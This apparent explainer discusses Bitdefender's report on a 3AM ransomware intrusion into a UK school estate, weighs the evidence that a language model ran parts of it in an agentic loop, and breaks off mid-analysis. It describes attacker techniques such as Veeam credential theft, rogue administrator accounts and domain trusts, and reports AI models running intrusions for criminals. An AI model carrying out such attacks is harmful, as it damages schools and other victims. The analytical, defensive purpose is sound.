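# The "hybrid AI" ransomware warning after the 3AM attack on UK schools

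## What was the warning, and who gave it?

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment, often after stealing copies. On 3 November 2026 the security company Bitdefender published its analysis of a September ransomware attack on a UK "school estate", its term for a set of schools whose networks are separate but connected. In *3AM Hits European Schools*, Marius Baciu attributed the break-in to an affiliate of 3AM, a criminal group that supplies ransomware for others to use, and judged that the affiliate had left part of the work to an AI model. Some of the activity had the pace of a person typing, while other stretches looked to Baciu like an agentic loop, a program that feeds each command's result to a language model and runs what the model writes next. Bitdefender calls this mixture a hybrid attack.

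*3AM Ransomware Used Human-AI Hybrid Tactics in UK School Estate* (Coker, 2026), an article in the trade magazine Infosecurity, quotes the warning, which is a forecast by Bitdefender's researchers. They expect hybrid attacks to become more common in 2027 because it makes economic sense for criminals to set the goals themselves and leave the mechanical work to a model. The claim is modest in one respect, since Baciu stressed that nothing in the attacker's toolkit was new and that an attack involving AI need not be inventive to succeed. If the forecast holds, the main change will be in how much human labour an intrusion takes.

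Bitdefender sells security software and monitoring to businesses and published the analysis on its business blog, so readers should allow for a commercial interest in the threat. Baciu acknowledges that the researchers had no access to the machine the attacker worked from, which is a large gap in the evidence, and that they inferred the model's involvement from the attacker's behaviour. The only public sources on the case are this report and the press coverage of it.

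The "hybrid AI" warning came only from Bitdefender. Britain's official cyber agency, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), issued its own warnings three weeks later, and the two are easily confused. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reported on 24 November that the agency had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, none of them exploiting new kinds of weakness. The NCSC's *Cyber chief*, published the same week, predicted AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

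### How a ransomware attack normally runs

The NCSC and the National Crime Agency, Britain's lead agencies on cyber crime, described the usual ways ransomware criminals get into networks in a 2023 white paper, *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*. Criminals scan the internet for devices with known flaws, try common passwords on login pages, or reuse passwords leaked in earlier breaches. Most gather access to networks in bulk and only afterwards pick out the victims that look profitable.

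Once inside, the attacker looks for accounts with wider powers. Organisations usually group their Windows machines into an Active Directory domain, which has a directory of accounts and computers. Anyone with a domain administrator's password can log on to almost any machine in the domain, so attackers search for stored credentials. They often also create their own administrator account in case the stolen one stops working. A larger organisation may have several domains, each with its own directory. Administrators can link two domains with a domain trust, which lets accounts from one log on to the other. In the school estate, the attacker set up such trusts, which allowed a break-in at one point to reach other schools.

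Much of this work needs no malicious software. Windows comes with tools for managing machines remotely, including PowerShell, a scripting program, and WMI (Windows Management Instrumentation), an interface for running commands on other machines. Security specialists call it "living off the land" when attackers use legitimate tools already on the victim's machines instead of custom malware. System administrators need the same tools daily, so security software cannot simply block them. Baciu cites an earlier Bitdefender study of about 700,000 security incidents, in which 84% of the high-severity attacks involved such tools. In the school estate, the attacker relied on Windows' own tools and a handful of publicly available ones, except for the encryptor, the program that scrambles the files at the end.

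Before encrypting data as the last step, attackers copy files that the victim would not want published and delete or disable backups, since an organisation that can restore its data has less reason to pay. Many victims notice nothing until the encryption stage. The criminals then threaten both to keep the data locked and to leak or sell the copies, which is usually called double extortion. According to the NCSC and National Crime Agency, some groups now skip encryption and rely on the stolen data alone, for instance against healthcare services, where patient privacy matters most.

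The same agencies say ransomware became a workable business in 2013, when the criminals behind a program called CryptoLocker combined strong encryption with payment in cryptocurrency. For some years ransomware mostly locked single devices. Later, criminals began locking whole networks, demanding more money and dividing the work among themselves.

In ransomware-as-a-service, one group supplies the ransomware and typically also runs the site where victims negotiate. Affiliates break into networks and deploy the ransomware for a share of the ransom. An affiliate may have bought access to the network from an access broker, a criminal who collects and sells such access. This arrangement has lowered the skill an attacker needs and made blame hard to assign. The NCSC and National Crime Agency consider it often impossible to attribute an incident to a single responsible actor.

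In Bitdefender's warning, the name 3AM identifies the software and the brand behind it. The AI use that Baciu inferred was by one affiliate, and it does not show that the 3AM group supplies AI tools or that its other affiliates have any.

### The 3AM group

3AM, also written ThreeAM, came to public notice as a fallback for another ransomware program. *3AM*, a report by the security company Symantec, describes an intrusion in which an affiliate tried to deploy LockBit, a better-known ransomware brand, and switched to 3AM when the network's defences blocked it. The attackers got 3AM onto three machines, but security software stopped it on two of them.

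The encryptor appeared to belong to no known family. Its developers wrote it in the programming language Rust and built it to shut down security and backup programs before encrypting files and to delete Windows' recovery snapshots afterwards. It gave each encrypted file the ending ".threeamtime". In the ransom note, the criminals called 3 a.m. "the time of mysticism" and threatened to sell the victim's financial documents and personal data if no deal followed, so the first documented case already involved double extortion. Symantec had seen only that one attack. Its researchers noted that most new ransomware families soon disappear, but thought a LockBit affiliate's interest in this one made it more likely to reappear.

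Sources disagree about when 3AM began. Coker says its encryptor was first observed in February 2023, while RansomLook's *3am*, a page on a public tracker of ransomware groups, says the family emerged in "late 2023". Symantec published on 13 September 2023, and SiliconANGLE's *New ‘3AM’ ransomware strain used in place of failed LockBit attack* (2023) appeared the same day. The February date comes from the news site BleepingComputer, whose article is partly reproduced in Vumetric's *Hackers use new 3AM ransomware to save failed LockBit attack* (2023). BleepingComputer knew of a 3AM attack in February but could not obtain a sample, so Coker's wording about the encryptor goes slightly beyond the evidence. WatchGuard's *Ransomware*, a directory entry on the group, lists both February and September 2023. These dates are compatible, since the earliest attack on public record was in February and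 the first technical description came in September, but "late 2023" fits neither very well.

Researchers can only infer who runs 3AM. In *ThreeAM ransomware*, analysts at the French security company Intrinsec judged it likely that 3AM operates under the reorganised Conti syndicate, a Russian-speaking ransomware organisation that had broken up. Citing overlaps in server infrastructure, they pointed in particular to Royal, one of Conti's successors. They also found signs that 3AM was testing a new way to pressure victims on the social network X, where bots may have publicised thefts to followers of the victims' official accounts. The press reported these findings in January 2024, as Vumetric's *Researchers link 3AM ransomware to Conti, Royal cybercrime gangs* (2024) records, but Intrinsec states that its clients had the report in July 2023. If that date is right, specialists were studying 3AM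 about two months before Symantec described it publicly.

The group has never been among the most prolific, but it has stayed active. By the end of August 2026, RansomLook had counted 96 posts on the group's leak site, where it names victims and publishes their data. The latest was dated 29 August, twelve days before the first recorded activity in the school estate. Victims who pay do not normally appear on such sites, so the true number of attacks is probably higher. The victims listed in August were a news organisation, an industrial firm and a Californian casino. This mix looks like the opportunism that the NCSC and National Crime Agency describe, and does not suggest that the group specialises in schools.

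By 2025, some 3AM affiliates were using a more elaborate method to break in. Sophos' *A familiar playbook with a twist*, published that May, describes one such case in detail. The attackers first signed an employee's email address up to numerous mailing lists, a technique known as email bombing, and 24 unwanted messages arrived within three minutes. As the messages came in, a caller posing as the company's IT department, and displaying its real phone number, offered to help. The employee granted remote access through Quick Assist, a support program included with Windows. The attackers then hid a backdoor in a virtual machine, a simulated computer running inside the real one, where the security software could not detect it.

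The attackers stayed for nine days and copied out about 868 gigabytes of data. They then used the organisation's one server without an endpoint agent (security software that records activity on a machine and can block it) to try to encrypt 88 computers with 3AM. Sophos' software stopped the encryption on the machines it protected, and most of the damage was limited to the unprotected server. Microsoft had already described the fake support call tactic in May 2024, in connection with another group.

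The school case is similar in that the attacker also worked from an unmanaged host, meaning a machine with no endpoint agent. But Coker reports that Bitdefender could not determine how the attacker first entered the school network, so a fake support call there is only a possibility.

### How the press carried the story

Ahmed (2026) covered the report for the site Hackread on the day it came out, in *3AM Ransomware Hits 37 UK School Systems in Suspected AI-Assisted Attack*. Coker and several others followed on 4 November. These articles all retell Bitdefender's account, so their agreement doesn't independently confirm it. Some reporters and editors also blurred important points when they shortened it.

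Baciu documented a single intrusion into one estate, which then spread between the connected networks of several schools. A reader of the IT Pro coverage could easily picture a series of separate break-ins, because the headline of Woollacott (2026), *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities*, continued "after attacks on schools", and a line beneath it mentioned a "campaign". Some of the confusion starts with Bitdefender, since Baciu wrote "European Schools" in the title but described the affiliate breaching "a school in the UK" in the text. Both are defensible descriptions of an estate, but neither makes the number of attacks clear.

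The coverage also made broader claims of novelty than Bitdefender did. Baciu called this the first case of its kind that Bitdefender had investigated, and in the passage Coker quotes, the company called it the first it had documented in Europe. Both statements were about Bitdefender's own casework. Woollacott opened with "first case of this kind", and Coker himself called the operation "unique". IT Pro's *'It’s a marker of where extortion tradecraft is heading'* had already covered another company's claim, in July 2026, to have found a ransomware operation run entirely by a language model.

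Coverage of AI's role varied widely. Ahmed's headline includes the word "suspected", and Ofonagoro (2026), in *37 Machines Encrypted in UK School AI-assisted Ransomware Attack*, summarised the finding as signs of possible AI use. Woollacott's article had "AI-automated attacks" under the headline. Ladner (2026), in *Kriminelle Mensch-Maschine-Teamarbeit bei Ransomware-Attacke auf Schule in Großbritannien* for the German site Netzpalaver, went furthest and wrote that the attack proves AI agents are joining organised ransomware crime. An inference from behaviour in one case cannot prove that. Even the cautious "AI-assisted" is awkward here, because Baciu reserves that term for attacks in which people use AI to help build their tools, and the claim about the school attack is that a model helped run the intrusion.

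The figure 37 refers to machines. Ahmed's headline, "37 UK School Systems", is accurate if "systems" means computers, but the truncated image caption, "Hits 37 UK School", looks like a count of schools. Ofonagoro's headline avoids this ambiguity by naming machines and a single school. The accounts differ on how many other machines the attacker touched. Ladner reports about 47 affected systems, while Coker reports that the attacker reached 50 machines and encrypted 37 of them. Coker writes "decrypting" instead of "encrypting" at one point, an obvious slip.

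## What happened inside the school network?

The recorded part of the intrusion lasted nine days, from Thursday 10 September to Saturday 19 September 2026. Coker gives Bitdefender's timeline day by day, and Baciu explains several of the techniques. The attacker spent most of that time collecting passwords and administrator rights, then linked the schools' networks and encrypted the machines on the last day.

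### Entry and the backup passwords

Bitdefender could not establish how the attacker got in, so the timeline starts with the attacker already inside the network. The attacker could have used any of the usual methods, including buying access from a broker. The time of year also fits a known pattern. According to the Department for Education's *Attacks and the school year*, a guidance page for schools in England, ransomware attacks on those schools have historically been most common at the September return. New staff accounts also give criminals more opportunities for phishing, which uses messages to trick people into handing over passwords. Phishing is therefore plausible here, but the time of year is not evidence that the attacker used it.

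The attacker's first recorded activity was on 10 September, when they stole passwords from the estate's backup system, which ran Veeam, a product many businesses use. Backup software has to log on to other machines to copy their data, so it stores their passwords in a form it can turn back into plain text. Windows has a built-in function for this, the Data Protection API, which encrypts a secret so that only the same user or the same machine can decrypt it. An attacker who controls the machine can call the same function, and Coker reports that the passwords were decrypted this way. Baciu found a published Veeam script among the attacker's tools, so the attacker probably did not have to work out the method.

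Reading these passwords normally takes administrator rights on the backup server. So the attacker must already have had considerable control of at least one important machine by 10 September, and may have first broken in days or weeks earlier.

Accounts in a backup system tend to have broad privileges. Two days after the theft, the attacker was logging in to other machines with stolen administrator credentials. Coker does not say where these came from, but the backup system is the most likely source because the timeline shows no other theft before that date. An attacker who controls a backup server can also destroy the backups, although neither Coker nor Baciu describes any tampering at this stage.

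Ransomware crews have used the technique before. The DFIR Report, a website that publishes accounts of intrusions, describes another case in which the attackers moved to a backup server within three days. They used PowerShell scripts to extract and decrypt Veeam passwords through the same Windows function, and they too created new administrator accounts.

### Commands to other machines

Over the weekend of 12 and 13 September, the attacker tried to use the stolen passwords to take control of more machines. Coker reports that the attacker tested connections to other hosts from a machine where SQL Server, Microsoft's database program, was the "parent process", meaning it had started the attacker's commands. A database program has little reason to open a command line, and when one does, an attacker has often taken it over to run commands with its rights. Coker does not identify the machine,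 but it may have been the backup server again, since Veeam can keep its records in an SQL Server database.

The attacker then used the stolen administrator credentials to send commands to the WMI service on the target. Either a person or a model read the output of each command and chose the next one. Several attempts failed, and Bitdefender treats the steady pace of the retries as important evidence that a model was involved.

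WMI can start a program on another machine but does not send back the program's output, so an attacker has to store the output somewhere and collect it separately. Baciu mentions a remote execution tool in the style of Impacket, a public collection of code for communicating with Windows machines over a network. Such tools commonly write the output to a temporary file. Coker quotes the researchers as saying that the attacker used the registry, Windows' database of settings, as a transport channel, which they considered unusual. Coker's article places the remark beside the later file theft and does not explain what data went through the registry. It could have been command output or the stolen files.

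### New administrators and stolen files

On Monday 14 September, the attacker took steps to keep access even if the stolen passwords stopped working. One step was running Mimikatz, a publicly available tool that extracts passwords and other logon secrets from a Windows machine's memory. On a server, these can include the credentials of any administrator who has recently logged on.

The attacker also created two domain-administrator accounts, each by a different method, though Coker does not describe the methods. The attacker probably made two in case staff found and deleted one but missed the other. A rogue account like this is listed in the domain's directory beside the genuine ones and logs on with a valid password, so its activity is hard to tell from a real administrator's unless someone checks who created the account. Ladner mentions only one rogue administrator, probably for brevity.

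In Coker's account, the attacker next stole 40 finance-related files. The attacker gathered them with robocopy, a Windows program for copying files in bulk, and uploaded them to the server used to direct the intrusion. The upload used the type of web request that a browser sends when someone submits a form, which most networks let out.

The theft of forty files was small compared with the 868 gigabytes that 3AM attackers took in the case Sophos described in 2025, which suggests that the attacker looked for particular documents rather than copying everything within reach. Financial documents are useful for extortion and may also help criminals judge how much a victim can afford to pay. Neither Coker nor Ladner mentions the theft of pupil or staff records, which is mildly reassuring. However, a domain administrator could probably have opened such records, and investigators can count only the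 copying that left traces.

Coker's timeline has no entries for the next four days. The attacker may have been waiting for the weekend, when fewer staff would notice anything, but nobody has published an explanation for the gap.

### How one breach became several

The schools on the estate did not all share one domain. This separation limits the damage from a break-in, because an administrator account in one school's domain isn't recognised in another's. On Saturday 19 September, the attacker removed that barrier by joining three domains with two-way trusts, then extended the rogue administrator's access across the estate. Coker reports that this took about three hours.

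Suppose schools A and B each have a domain. Each domain has at least one domain controller, a server that holds the directory and checks logons. If B trusts A, someone with an account at A can log on to a computer at B, because B's controller accepts the check that A's controller has made. In a two-way trust, someone with an account at B can also log on at A. Administrators set up trusts so that, for example, a teacher who works at both schools needs only one account.

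A trust lets an administrator at A log on at B, but the account starts with few rights there, and someone with authority at B has to grant it more. Coker says that the attacker "pushed the backdoor account's access across the estate", which presumably refers to this step. Afterwards, the attacker could control machines in all three domains with one account and one password, without having to break into each school separately.

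Building a trust is fiddly because both domains must be configured to match. Each keeps its own record of the trust, including the other domain's name, the trust's direction and a shared secret. The domain controllers use the secret to open a secure channel, over which they pass logon requests to each other. If one side has no record, or the two secrets differ, the channel fails. Each domain's servers must also be able to look up the other's network addresses. Baciu notes that a single wrong detail stops the trust from working. After building the trusts, the attacker ran diagnostic checks and restarted the service that maintains the secure channel, which suggests that the trusts did not work at first. Bitdefender considers this episode the clearest example of hybrid working, though Baciu presents that as an interpretation.

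Because a trust must be configured on both sides, creating one normally takes administrator rights in both domains. The attacker must therefore have held powerful credentials for all three domains before the trusts existed, a point the press coverage largely missed. In that sense, the other schools' defences had already failed. The trusts made the access more convenient and more durable, since a single rogue account could now replace several stolen ones. Coker does not say how the attacker obtained the credentials for the other domains. A backup system serving the whole estate would explain it, and Bitdefender's later advice against keeping privileged credentials for several domains in one place fits that explanation.

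Windows automatically creates trusts between domains in the same "forest", a family of domains under common administration. The attacker had to create them by hand, which suggests that the schools' networks had developed independently and were connected later.

3AM's affiliates have shown an interest in trusts before. The tools seen in 3AM attacks include a Windows utility that lists a network's existing trusts, according to *Threat Profile* (2025), a dossier on the group by the security company Blackpoint Cyber. An attacker who finds an existing trust can use it. Creating one is more conspicuous because administrators rarely do so, and Baciu points out that it is easy to set an alert for a new trust. Even so, Coker reports that Bitdefender has seen trusts between domains used in other ransomware incidents.

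### Encryption and the damage figures

With the domains joined, the attacker reached 50 machines from an unmanaged host that no security software monitored. Security agents on other machines can still detect connections from such a host, but these connections come from inside the network and use a valid administrator's credentials.

The attacker then tried to remove the endpoint agents from the machines that had them. Coker and Ladner both call this an attempt, and neither says how often it succeeded. Ladner adds that the attackers deleted backups of the "system state", the settings and core files that Windows needs to restore a working machine. On a domain controller, a system-state backup also includes the directory of accounts, so losing it makes a damaged domain much harder to rebuild. These backups are separate from the copies of documents and databases that a product such as Veeam holds.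 It is unknown whether the estate's main backups survived, though this probably mattered more to the recovery than anything else the attacker did that day.

Finally, the attacker locked 37 machines with the 3AM encryptor, the only custom malware in the operation. According to Baciu, the Windows programs the attacker used besides PowerShell and WMI included *reg*, which edits the registry; *netsh*, which changes network and firewall settings; *rundll32*, which runs code stored in library files; and utilities for managing domains and scheduling tasks. The tools brought in from outside (Mimikatz, the Veeam script and the Impacket-style tool) were all of kinds that anyone can download. A capable attacker could have assembled the same kit without AI.

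The published figures for the damage differ because they count different things. By Coker's figures, the attacker reached 13 machines without encrypting them. Security software may have protected some of them, or the attacker may have left them alone. Ladner reports "about 47" affected systems across several domains but does not define "affected". That number could include every machine the attacker changed, encrypted or not, or it could come from a different count in Bitdefender's material. Ladner and Coker agree on the most important figure, the 37 encrypted machines.

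Even the figure of 37 machines is hard to interpret, because none of these accounts gives the total number of machines on the network or the number of servers among the 37. The loss of a few servers that hold registers, timetables and safeguarding records could disrupt every school connected to them, while losing 37 classroom computers would be a nuisance.

The number of schools is also unclear. Ofonagoro describes three compromised networks, which matches the three domains, but several schools can share one domain and a large school can have more than one. Ladner treats the domains as belonging to a single school. Baciu, who had access to the investigation, writes that the attacker used the trusts to "reach other schools", so the attack affected at least two.

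### The victim and the aftermath

Nobody has publicly identified the school network. The published accounts do not say where in the UK it is, how many pupils it has or whether any lessons were lost. They also give no ransom demand and do not say whether anyone paid, how long recovery took or whether the criminals published the 40 files. Security companies often withhold a victim's name, so we can infer little from its absence about how serious the attack was. A post on 3AM's leak site could eventually identify the network, but RansomLook's August count is too early to include one.

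The Department for Education's *Active Learning Trust*, a case study of a ransomware attack on a different group of schools, describes how staff found at 6.30 one July morning that they could not open their documents. The ransomware had encrypted files across ten sites, and several schools could not use the system that holds their pupil and administrative records. Managers, IT staff and outside specialists spent the next nine days on the response, which included resetting every staff and student password. The school estate hit by 3AM probably needed a similar reset, since its attacker had held administrator rights in three domains, but whether it did one is not public.

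The attack is easy to confuse with another school data theft reported that week. Tes' *Cyberattack leads to online leak of schools' data* (2026), an article in a British education magazine, reported on 4 November that attackers had stolen 320,000 files from a council's school network in Bristol and published them online, affecting dozens of schools. The details differ from Bitdefender's case, in which 40 files are known to have been stolen, and there is no known link between the two.

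## What does "hybrid AI" mean?

At the start of the report on the school attack, Baciu divides attacks involving AI into three broad categories. In an AI-generated attack, a model writes the malware. In an AI-assisted attack, human programmers build the tools and use AI to work faster. In an AI-operated attack, a model works inside the victim's network as a human intruder would, choosing and writing commands, reading the results and adjusting. Baciu found that the school attack fitted no single category and called it a hybrid.

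### Malware made with AI

Baciu's example of an AI-generated attack is the work of APT36, an espionage group based in Pakistan that mainly targets the Indian government and its embassies. *APT36* (Schipor, Vrabie and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the group was using AI to produce new malware every day, often in little-used programming languages that security software is poorly tuned to recognise. It calls this malware "vibeware", a play on "vibe coding", the practice of letting a model write software from loose instructions.

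Much of the code was bad. One program, meant to steal passwords from browsers, still had a template placeholder instead of the attackers' server address, so it could never send anything back. The group compensated by infecting most victims with several programs at once, so that it kept its access if defenders blocked one. The researchers found clear traces of AI in the code, including metadata from AI code editors. But people still did the hacking by hand, as a typing error in a command sent to an infected machine helped to show.

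Baciu's example of the AI-assisted category is an espionage campaign against governments in Central Asia, which Bitdefender links to China with medium confidence. Zugec (2026), in *SilkParasite*, describes seven families of remote access tools and considers them the work of professional programmers. The traces of AI were small, such as test code left in a finished program and an encryption key setting that still read "change_this_key". Human programmers also leave such things behind, and Bitdefender has only medium confidence that AI helped.

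Zugec separates the two campaigns by whether AI or people did most of the building, calling APT36's malware "primarily generated" and SilkParasite's "primarily assisted". The difference is one of degree, and Bitdefender has not always applied it consistently. Schipor and colleagues described "AI assistance" in the APT36 malware, which Baciu now lists as AI-generated.

### Attacks run by AI

As Baciu points out, the first two categories describe how malware is made, and the third describes who, or what, is running the attack. These are separate questions about an attack, since a person can deploy malware that a model wrote. The AI-run parts of the school attack would be the opposite case, a model running an intrusion with tools that people wrote, because the attacker's toolkit contained nothing new.

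Baciu names an earlier Bitdefender investigation for each of the first two categories but none for the third. The school attack did not fit the third category because a person seemed to be at the keyboard for part of it. So "hybrid" here means a mixture of an AI-operated intrusion and an ordinary human-operated one. The scheme has no category for ordinary intrusions because it covers only attacks that involve AI. Readers could easily think that "hybrid" means a blend of the three categories.

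Bitdefender has also used "hybrid" in another sense. In March, Schipor and colleagues wrote that APT36 had a "hybrid approach", meaning that the group kept its established tools in case the AI-written ones failed.

### How an agentic loop works

A language model on its own only produces text. To act on a computer, it needs a second program, often called a harness, that runs what the model writes and returns the result. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, describes a cycle in which the model plans, selects a tool, uses it and evaluates the outcome before deciding on the next step.

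Suppose a school's office printer stops working after staff move it to another room, and a technician gives the problem to an agent on the office computer.

1. The technician sets the goal: make this computer print to that printer again, and change nothing else.
2. The model writes a command that lists the computer's printer settings.
3. The harness runs the command and returns the output to the model. It shows that the computer is still sending documents to the printer's old network address.
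4. The model writes a command that looks up the new address and another that enters it in the settings. The harness runs both.
5. A test page fails. The harness returns the error, which says that the computer has the wrong driver, the software that prepares documents for a particular printer.
6. The model writes a command that installs the right driver, then tries the test page again. It prints, and the loop stops.

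The technician chose which printer to work on, gave the agent access to the computer, limited what it could change and decided whether the result was good enough. In its loop, the agent chose the order of the checks, wrote the commands, interpreted the error and picked a fix.

If installing the driver meant removing one that another printer needed, the model might stop for confirmation or go ahead, depending on the model, how the harness was configured and how clearly the technician had stated the limit.

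Ordinary automation could do part of this job. The technician could write a script that enters a new address, prints a test page and tries again three times if the page fails. The script could also install another driver if the technician had foreseen that error. If an error occurred that nobody had foreseen, the script would stop or repeat the failed step, and a person would have to rewrite it. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of research on such systems, draws the same distinction between earlier security automation, which mostly followed predefined workflows that people updated by hand, and agents, which revise their actions as results come in.

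Criminals have used scripts for years, so repeated attempts alone do not show that an AI model is involved. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) reports on a ransomware operation that the security company Sysdig attributes to an AI agent, and examines whether each new command addressed the specific error before it. Campus Technology's *AI Ransomware Can Now Run Much of an Attack Without Human Help* (2026) also uses this ability to adapt to distinguish agentic AI from conventional attack automation. The test rules out a simple script, but a person who reads the error and types a correction would also pass it.

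### Who did what in the school attack

According to Woollacott, Bitdefender's researchers thought the person picked the objectives, while the model interpreted command output and retried the commands that failed. If they were right, the affiliate decided to join the schools' domains, and the model worked out why a trust between two of them was failing.

Baciu thinks a model suits that kind of configuration work because the fix comes from reading an error and trying again. Coker, paraphrasing Baciu, writes that the fix comes from "a human reading the error", which assigns the model's part of the job to a person.

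According to Coker, Bitdefender's researchers said the approach required no skill or money that the attackers did not already have. If so, the model mainly saved a competent affiliate some tedious work, which is a smaller change than enabling an unskilled criminal to attack a network.

The split between human and AI work was probably less clear. Baciu also describes simple commands sent at the pace of someone reading the output and deciding what to do next, so the person seems to have done some of the mechanical work. The person also may not have set every goal. Bitdefender infers the human role from the longer pauses between tasks, but those pauses do not show what the person was doing. The affiliate might have asked a model how to reach the other schools, and the model might have suggested joining the domains.

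### Two arrangements under one label

Bitdefender could not tell which model the attacker used, whether it ran on the attacker's own hardware, or whether a person was copying text between the model and the implant, the attacker's foothold on the victim's network. "Hybrid" therefore covers at least two different arrangements. In one, software runs the model's commands automatically. In the other, the attacker pastes an error message into a chatbot, copies the command it suggests and runs it.

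Baciu defines an agentic loop as a program, but in the copy-and-paste arrangement a person does that program's job. If the attack worked this way, the words "Part Agentic Loop" in the report's title are wrong, although "hybrid" still fits. Baciu's more careful statement, that parts of the attack behaved like an agentic loop, holds whether a person or a program did this job.

The difference matters for Bitdefender's 2027 forecast, which rests on the economics of the hybrid approach. An automated loop lets the affiliate work on another victim while it runs, so the same crew could attack more organisations. Pasting messages into a chatbot can save the affiliate from looking things up, but someone still has to be at the keyboard for every attempt. This saves much less labour, so it gives much less reason to expect more attacks.

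The affiliate would also have less control over an automated attack. A person who copies each command sees it before it runs and can reject one that might raise an alarm or break something. With an automated loop, the affiliate may learn of a mistake only after the command has run.

Other arrangements fall between these two. For example, a harness can wait for a person to approve each command. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that some AI frameworks are designed to allow human involvement, but that people increasingly leave critical decisions to the AI anyway. An affiliate who approved every command without reading it would be leaving those decisions to the AI.

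### Other names for AI-run attacks

Sysdig calls an attacker of this kind an "agentic threat actor". *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane* (Clark, June 2026) defines it as one whose operations are driven by a language-model harness "rather than a human at the keyboard". By Bitdefender's account, a person typed the commands in the school attack, so that attacker does not meet this definition.

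A month later, in the JADEPUFFER report, Clark defined an agentic threat actor as an operator whose attack capability comes from an AI agent rather than a human-driven toolkit. This definition is weaker because it allows for a person directing the agent, so the 3AM affiliate might qualify for part of the intrusion. Both definitions apply to the attacker rather than the attack, which makes mixed cases hard to classify, since the same affiliate could stop being an agentic threat actor from one hour to the next.

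"Fully autonomous" ought to be a stronger claim still. Graslie (2026), in *Defaulting on tech debt*, also written for Sysdig, applies the term to JADEPUFFER but says that a human picked the victim and set up the infrastructure. If picking the victim counts as setting the goal, that operation also fits Bitdefender's summary of a hybrid attack, in which a person sets the goals and a model does the work. The two cases would then differ mainly in how often the person intervened. Clark, speaking to CyberScoop, more usefully distinguished between attacks that people script, attacks in which AI speeds up individual steps, and attacks driven from start to finish by the model's own decisions. The school attack would fall somewhere between the last two.

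Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the term "AI-orchestrated" for an espionage campaign that it disclosed in November 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The term implies that the model coordinated the steps of the attack, but it does not rule out human involvement. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the attackers used AI to automate 80–90% of the effort and limited human involvement to critical decision points. Bitdefender's description of a hybrid attack would fit that campaign reasonably well.

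Others have described the same campaign differently. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), a paper on export controls for AI, cites a law firm that used the term "AI-orchestrated" and a research institute that wrote of "autonomous cyber attacks". Csernatoni and Pawlak call it both "AI-assisted" and "autonomous" in one paper. The labels are too inconsistent to count or rank cases by, so a reader comparing reports of AI attacks has to look at what the people and the model each did.

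A numerical scale would avoid some of these problems. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) grades systems by autonomy from level 0 to level 3, and places most of the 47 offensive systems it examined at level 3, where they largely operate without human approval. An investigator could grade each stage of an intrusion separately, with a low level for commands a person typed and a higher one for retries a model handled. But this requires knowing how often a person intervened. Anthropic could study how the spies used its model because it ran the model itself, while Bitdefender had only the traces left on the victim's side.

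## How strong is the evidence that an AI model ran part of the attack?

The evidence makes it fairly likely that a language model wrote some of the attacker's commands. There is much weaker evidence that a program ran those commands with no person in between, as an agentic loop would. Bitdefender's researchers relied mainly on the timing of the retries, a mistaken call to the backup software and the style of the scripts. The timing is evidence of how the attacker worked, while the mistake and the style are mostly evidence of who or what wrote the code.

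### The timing of the retries

On 13 September the attacker ran a PowerShell command and sent it again, unchanged, 41 seconds later. After another 49 seconds the attacker sent a version with one call altered, and 47 seconds after that abandoned PowerShell for *wmic*, an older command-line program for WMI. The whole sequence took 137 seconds.

Baciu's argument depends on the switch to *wmic*, which required rewriting the whole command but arrived as quickly as the small changes before it. A person writing by hand should need noticeably longer to write a new command than to change a word in an old one, whereas a model can do either in seconds. Across nine retries, the delays ranged from 40 to 101 seconds, regardless of the size of the change. Moving on to a new task took minutes, and before the retries began, the attacker had been sending simpler commands two to sixteen minutes apart. Baciu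 interprets this pattern as a person choosing each task and a model handling the retries.

Nine delays of that length total 6 to about 15 minutes. Coker writes of the "next" nine retries, which would put them after the three steps above and raise the maximum to about 17 minutes, but Baciu's wording could also mean that the three are among the nine. Either way, the recorded intrusion lasted nine days, or about 13,000 minutes, so these delays account for about 0.1 per cent of it. The attacker was presumably idle for most of those days, so the delays would be a larger share of the actual working time. Even so, about 15 minutes of retries is weak evidence for Woollacott's statement that the attackers relied "heavily on AI".

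The delays also include more than writing time. Each command had to reach the other machine and run, and the attacker then had to fetch and read the output. The command repeated unchanged needed no writing, so its delay of about 41 seconds is a rough estimate of this overhead. If the overhead was the same each time, the attacker had about eight seconds to alter the call and six to produce the rewrite. Typing a 150-character command at 40 words a minute, an ordinary speed, takes 45 seconds.

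This calculation makes it less likely that someone typed the new command from scratch. But it assumes that the overhead was constant, and it may not have been. A person might have waited 41 seconds before deciding that the first attempt had hung, then reacted faster once the problem was familiar. The calculation also isn't evidence against someone having pasted in a command they already had.

Nine retries is a small sample, and the longest delay was two and a half times the shortest. With so few retries, the correlation between the size of a change and the delay would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant by the usual test, so a moderate tendency for bigger changes to take longer could easily be missed. If the researchers chose this sequence because it looked regular, its regularity is even weaker evidence.

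The bigger gap is that Baciu expects a person to take longer but cites no measurements of how quickly experienced intruders retry a failed command. There seem to be no published figures for this. Some of the coverage was less cautious. Ladner writes that only agents could have analysed error messages and changed configurations so quickly. That is too strong, because a person can also send the same command again after 41 seconds. Ahmed's summary, that the timing suggests "possible AI-assisted troubleshooting", is closer to what the figures support.

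### The Veeam error and the style of the scripts

Veeam, the estate's backup product, has a web interface that accepts requests from other programs. The attacker called this interface using a port and a login method that do not match Veeam's documentation. Baciu considers this typical of writing from memory rather than from the manual. Language models are prone to such errors because they often reconstruct technical details from their training data, and the result can be plausible but wrong.

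The wrong port number is the most specific of the signs, though a person could also have made the error by misremembering the port, guessing, or following instructions for a different version of the product. The attacker had a published Veeam script that extracted the stored passwords, and a tool that others have used normally has the right port numbers. The faulty call therefore looks like new, untested code. That suggests the attacker was improvising, and a model is one tool they might have used.

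The scripts came in numbered revisions, labelled their output and wrote confirmation files, which show that a step has worked. Chatbots often write code this way, but each habit also has an ordinary use, particularly in this intrusion. Programmers commonly number their drafts. An attacker who can't see a remote program's output has good reason to write a file confirming that it ran, and labels help when several results end up in one place.

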